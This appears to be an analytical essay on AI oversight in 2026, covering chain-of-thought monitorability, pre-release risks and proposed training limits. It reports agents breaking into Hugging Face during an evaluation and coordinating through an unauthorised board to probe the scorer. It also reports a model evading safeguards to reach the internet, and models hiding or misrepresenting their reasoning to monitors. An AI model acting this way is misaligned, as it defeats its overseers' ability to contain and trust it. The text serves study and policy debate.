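The history of chain-of-thought monitoring is a test of how well one lesson from weaker models has lasted. The method matters for Bostrom's argument because a schemer and a well-intentioned model may have the same track record. If the schemer has to write out its plans, a developer can tell the two apart by reading them.

At first this worked well. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that models often stated their intention to cheat on a task, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". The monitor could be less capable than the model it checked. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the stronger o3-mini. OpenAI hoped the method would be one of the few tools for overseeing superhuman models. It also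 found that penalising bad thoughts taught a model to hide its intentions without stopping most of the misbehaviour, so it advised developers to leave the written reasoning alone. In July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the method promising but imperfect.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presented 13 ways of measuring how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. It reported that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two large training runs, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might be different. It also found that a smaller model given longer to reason could match a larger one while being easier to monitor, although this took more computing power. This safety advantage of smaller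 models does not depend on how much harm they can cause.

Nine months later OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The model tended to write down less of its reasoning and could do more without writing anything. It also had far more control over what it wrote. When testers gave models harmless instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of medium-length cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. In GPT-6 Astra, unlike in earlier models, this control grew markedly during reinforcement learning. Monitorability declined further with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the safety documentation that thezvi quoted.

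Pachocki gives several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and software tools, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. The models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them smarter before they write anything.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether greater capability explains the whole decline. It points out that the drop was larger than the earlier trend suggested, and that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more thinking internally. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes did not cause the increase in control. If so, the method will probably get weaker with every stronger model. If the critique is right, developers could reverse some of the decline, but a company that did so might fall behind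 one that didn't, and the critique warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is still useful. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without written reasoning. When Astra reasons at length, it is mostly about as easy to monitor as Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and monitors that see only a model's actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol. Those monitors can catch a model deleting files, but they can't easily tell deliberate underperformance from a mistake.

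OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra despite the decline, because its tests showed the model respecting restrictions more often than Sol did. This argument relies less on reading the model's reasoning and more on observing its behavior, which would be worthless as evidence if the model were planning a treacherous turn. Some of the evidence about behavior also came from reading Astra's reasoning, and a model that writes less may get fewer bad marks simply because there is less to read.

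### Lessons that last

A weak model gives better evidence that a safeguard will fail against stronger models than that it will work. If a weak model gets out of a sandbox, a stronger one probably can too, and the developer has to fix the hole. But a sandbox that holds the weak model may still not hold a stronger one. Similarly, a monitor that misses a clumsy model's sabotage will be no use against a skilful model, while one that catches it may not keep working as models improve.

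What companies learn about people from releasing a weak model remains fairly useful for stronger ones. Criminals who disguise a request for malware as a routine repair will try the same with the next model, and a company that took three days to answer an alarm will know that it needs more staff at night. Society's preparations also remain useful, because repaired flaws stay repaired, though a stronger model may find others.

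Good behaviour is the finding least likely to carry over from a weak model to a stronger one. A model may behave well because it was trained better, as OpenAI believes happened with Astra, but it may also have lacked the opportunity to misbehave or recognised that it was being tested. Neither of these last two will protect anyone from a stronger model. A developer should therefore not give a new model wider permissions just because the old one never abused its own.

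Experience with weak models can show which control methods are worth trying, but the developer has to measure them again on each stronger model. OpenAI did this with chain-of-thought monitoring. It gave Astra the tests it had built for the earlier models and found that its reassuring result from December 2025 didn't carry over.

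## Risks before release and proposed limits on training

A developer has to run a new model to measure what it can do, and the model can already do harm while it runs. By the time the developer decides whether to release the model, it has trained it for weeks or months, tested it many times and often let its own staff use it. An inability argument made only at release does not cover that earlier period.

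### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. At least one of the models behind the agents was unreleased. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

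METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

No decision about release could have prevented this attack, because OpenAI had not released the model and nobody had asked for the attack. The attack also shows a risk of thorough elicitation. If testers remove a model's refusals and it turns out to be strong, they have run an unrestricted attacker, and only the isolation of their computers protects anyone else. Testers don't yet know whether the model is weak, so they can't rely on its weakness to keep the test safe.

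A test that gives one agent one task doesn't measure what 700 agents can do when they pass files to one another. So a developer that runs thousands of copies of a model at once has to argue that all the copies together are too weak to be dangerous.

A second incident happened even earlier in a model's development. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Press Trust of India, describing OpenAI's account, reported that the model was an agent still in a training run.

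Inability arguments were arguably meant only to justify releases, so the developer needs another argument for training, testing and internal use. For a model above the danger threshold, that argument has to be about control.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company could keep a model for internal use if it seems too dangerous to sell. Mills, reporting for Axios on 24 November, describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to do this with future frontier models. Her unnamed sources say the strongest models have become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix this, but others aren't convinced and want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

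According to the sources, models pose risks before release partly because reinforcement learning can reward them for getting around a restriction if cheating raises their score. The most advanced internal models have also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The claim about hidden reasoning does fit the decline in monitorability that OpenAI has published. Much less public evidence supports the claim that some models can never be released safely, and the sources disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

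Keeping a model internal would remove most of the risk that outsiders misuse it, provided nobody steals the weights, but it would reduce the risk of misaligned action much less. An agent inside an AI company may have access to the company's code, computing clusters and the training of the next model, access that no customer would give it. An agent needs less skill to do damage where it already has access, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed. For harms such as sabotaging AI research, the danger threshold may therefore be lower inside the company than outside.

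Anthropic accepts the general point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic has acted on this to some extent. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

### A safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet

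To apply an inability argument to training, a developer would have to show before the run began that the model would stay too weak to cause severe harm throughout training. The developer can't test a model it hasn't built, so the second premise, that the model is below the danger threshold, becomes a forecast.

Testing during the training run helps, but the results come late. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability score of 6, and training raises its score by one point a week. If a full set of tests takes two weeks and training continues meanwhile, a model that scores 5 will be at 7 when the developer sees the result. The developer has to either act on any score of 4 or above or stop training during tests.

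A planned model's abilities are easier to forecast if it will be only slightly stronger than one the developer has tested thoroughly, because the old results are then a reasonable guide. Even so, Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear as OpenAI's models got better at prediction, which is a reason for caution.

A safety case for training will therefore usually need to include an argument that the model is contained, for example by isolated computers and monitoring that would catch an escape. OpenAI later adopted a rule that addresses this stage, requiring it to monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools. The company's safety review before internal use would have come too late for both the July and September incidents.

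Both companies want such arguments made before release. Pachocki proposes that, by the time anyone first uses a new model, leading developers agree on how to look for flaws in its safety case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

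### Pachocki's limits on log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies pause development at an agreed level of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can better monitor what they build. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

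The scores are easier to understand as probabilities. A log-perplexity of L means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L).

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than about 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
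| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small because they are per-token averages. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.69 assigns the correct text about 1,100 times the probability that a model at 0.76 does, since e^(100 × 0.07) ≈ 1,100.

Pachocki extrapolates the last row from recent progress. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that AI could help cause an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to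 keep up.

Under his proposal, the industry would choose a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and specify what developers had to achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he gave no value for the first limit and no date.

Unlike a test at release, Pachocki's proposal would limit which models a developer can build. In the earlier example, the developer could control models up to 4 and build models up to 8. A release test keeps the model at 8 off the market but lets the developer go on to build one at 10. Under Pachocki's proposal, the developer would first have to improve its methods of control, so the capability-controllability gap would stop growing.

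His limit also doesn't require anyone to know where the danger threshold is, which can't be determined from perplexity. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. If that is right, a limit at 0.70 might be stricter than necessary, or might already be too late. The uncertainty is still a reason to pause before reaching a score at which the company expects abilities it can't name or test for.

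### What perplexity misses

Perplexity depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two companies' models predict the same text equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 700. If the first model splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. With a limit at 0.65, only the second company would have to stop training.

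Dividing by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for both companies, removes the difference. If the text is 4,000 bytes long, both models need about 0.25 bits per byte. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests this measure, according to thezvi. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same data and Microsoft already used the same tokens. The score puts MAI-2 Base near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls the shared data a special case, and a permanent system would need other test sets. Companies would also have to keep those sets out of training, or a model might score well only because it had memorised them.

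The objection about tokens is mostly about arithmetic. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim still considers it unfair for a company to propose a common rule and leave its rivals to explain why the rule favours that company.

Later training is harder to limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges, including that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores. If the industry had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could apparently have built something close to GPT-5.2 without crossing it. A limit on pretraining alone would let companies continue with reinforcement learning, so limiting capabilities would depend mostly on the "other measurements", which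 nobody has specified.

A lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, suppose each token has only two possible values. One model gives the correct value a probability of 55% every time, so it is always right and scores 0.60. Another gives the correct value 90% on eight tokens out of ten and 30% on the other two. It is right 80% of the time but scores 0.33, because it is much more confident when it is right. A perplexity limit could block the second model and allow the first, which is more accurate. Between successive models from one company, such reversals are probably less of a problem than the gains from later training.

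The lowest possible score is also unknown, though it must be above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, the score will fall more slowly but each small improvement will bring a larger gain in intelligence. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. Equally spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger gains in intelligence.

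Companies might also game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that it would be trivial to deliberately worsen the score on a known dataset, but thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

Stein-Perlman's deeper objection applies to any limit on the models that companies train. Researchers would keep discovering better methods, and all of these could come into use at once when the limit was lifted or somebody stole them. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, require a delay before companies deploy new models. A limit on perplexity could still give time for safety work, but the longer it lasted without any limit on research, the larger the jump in capability might be when it ended.

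### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that risk prevention would have time to keep up with capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November and set out five principles for legislation and some steps Anthropic was taking on its own. These steps deal partly with research.

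Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if security and safety aren't good enough by then. Global News reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

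Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a stronger successor.

A fixed wait has more effect the more a new model speeds up research. Suppose work on the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help. Researchers continue with the old model during the wait, then switch to the new one. The table shows how many days the work takes in total.

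| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| 10 times | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only a week to the time between models if AI speeds up progress twofold, but with a tenfold speed-up it would double that time, and a 60-day wait would more than quintuple it. The wait therefore has little effect at today's pace but would slow runaway improvement substantially. Using METR's estimate that AI is nearly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic probably overstates the wait's present effect, because the estimate reflects all the AI help the company uses, while the wait withholds only the newest model.

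The two-week wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, so it doesn't depend on where the danger threshold is. But time alone doesn't make a model safe. SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so outside testers would struggle to finish in two weeks, before the new model began work on its successor. Research on alignment and security is also exempt from the wait, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is sensible, because the wait is meant to allow time for such research, but Anthropic decides which projects count. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might be safety work and also make the model more useful.

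Amodei's proposed law goes further than his company's own measures. As La Nación describes it, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards didn't match its capabilities. This resembles Pachocki's limit, except that a government would enforce it. The law would also need thresholds that a model could cross during training, and nobody has defined those.

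### A limit relative to people

Also on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits can rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also wants common thresholds, and to cross the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it could monitor its models.

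They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too much more capable than its overseers. If a system proposes a new financial order and nobody can follow its reasoning, people can accept or reject the proposal, but they can't really judge it. An inability argument doesn't cover this loss of control, because it can happen without an attack or accident.

The proposal needs a measure of how far a system exceeds people, but Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations, and calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity can compare models with one another, but it couldn't provide the human baseline, because a person's score at guessing the next token of computer code would be a very poor measure of their judgment. A more direct measure might be how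 often human experts can find a serious mistake in a system's work in a reasonable time. Altman is right to call the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, but it leaves out nearly everything a company would need to know to comply.

### Who checks, and who joins

Companies can agree on a limit only if they can find out who has crossed it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October in its S-1, the filing made before its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes the company did postpone something. But investors can't tell from the filing whether anyone used the time well. thezvi also quotes the S-1's statement that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own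 model development or release timelines".

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check some of this by running a common test set on a new base model, or by looking at records of when staff began using a model for research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have let evaluators do useful work but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that required audits and risk reports wouldn't be backed by enforcement. An evaluator who finds that a company has crossed a limit can't do much unless somebody has the power to stop the training run.

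OpenAI took a first step by publishing scores, which revealed commercially sensitive information, and Microsoft then published its own. Anthropic has not, and thezvi thinks securities law may make it difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after the listing ends. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies therefore want common rules.

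How many rivals have to join depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The United States has a much shorter lead over China than that, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would have it resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

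A few American companies and their government could gain enough time alone if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, a domestic limit would mostly delay the problem. Even a short delay could help negotiations, though. As thezvi complains, Amodei doesn't explain in detail why he expects AI to be safe to build, and Lifland's estimate is also a judgment that nobody can test yet.

Even if every rival joined, the companies would still need to know when to lift a limit. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. The new kind of monitor that Pachocki wants might work on every model below the limit and still fail on the first one above it.
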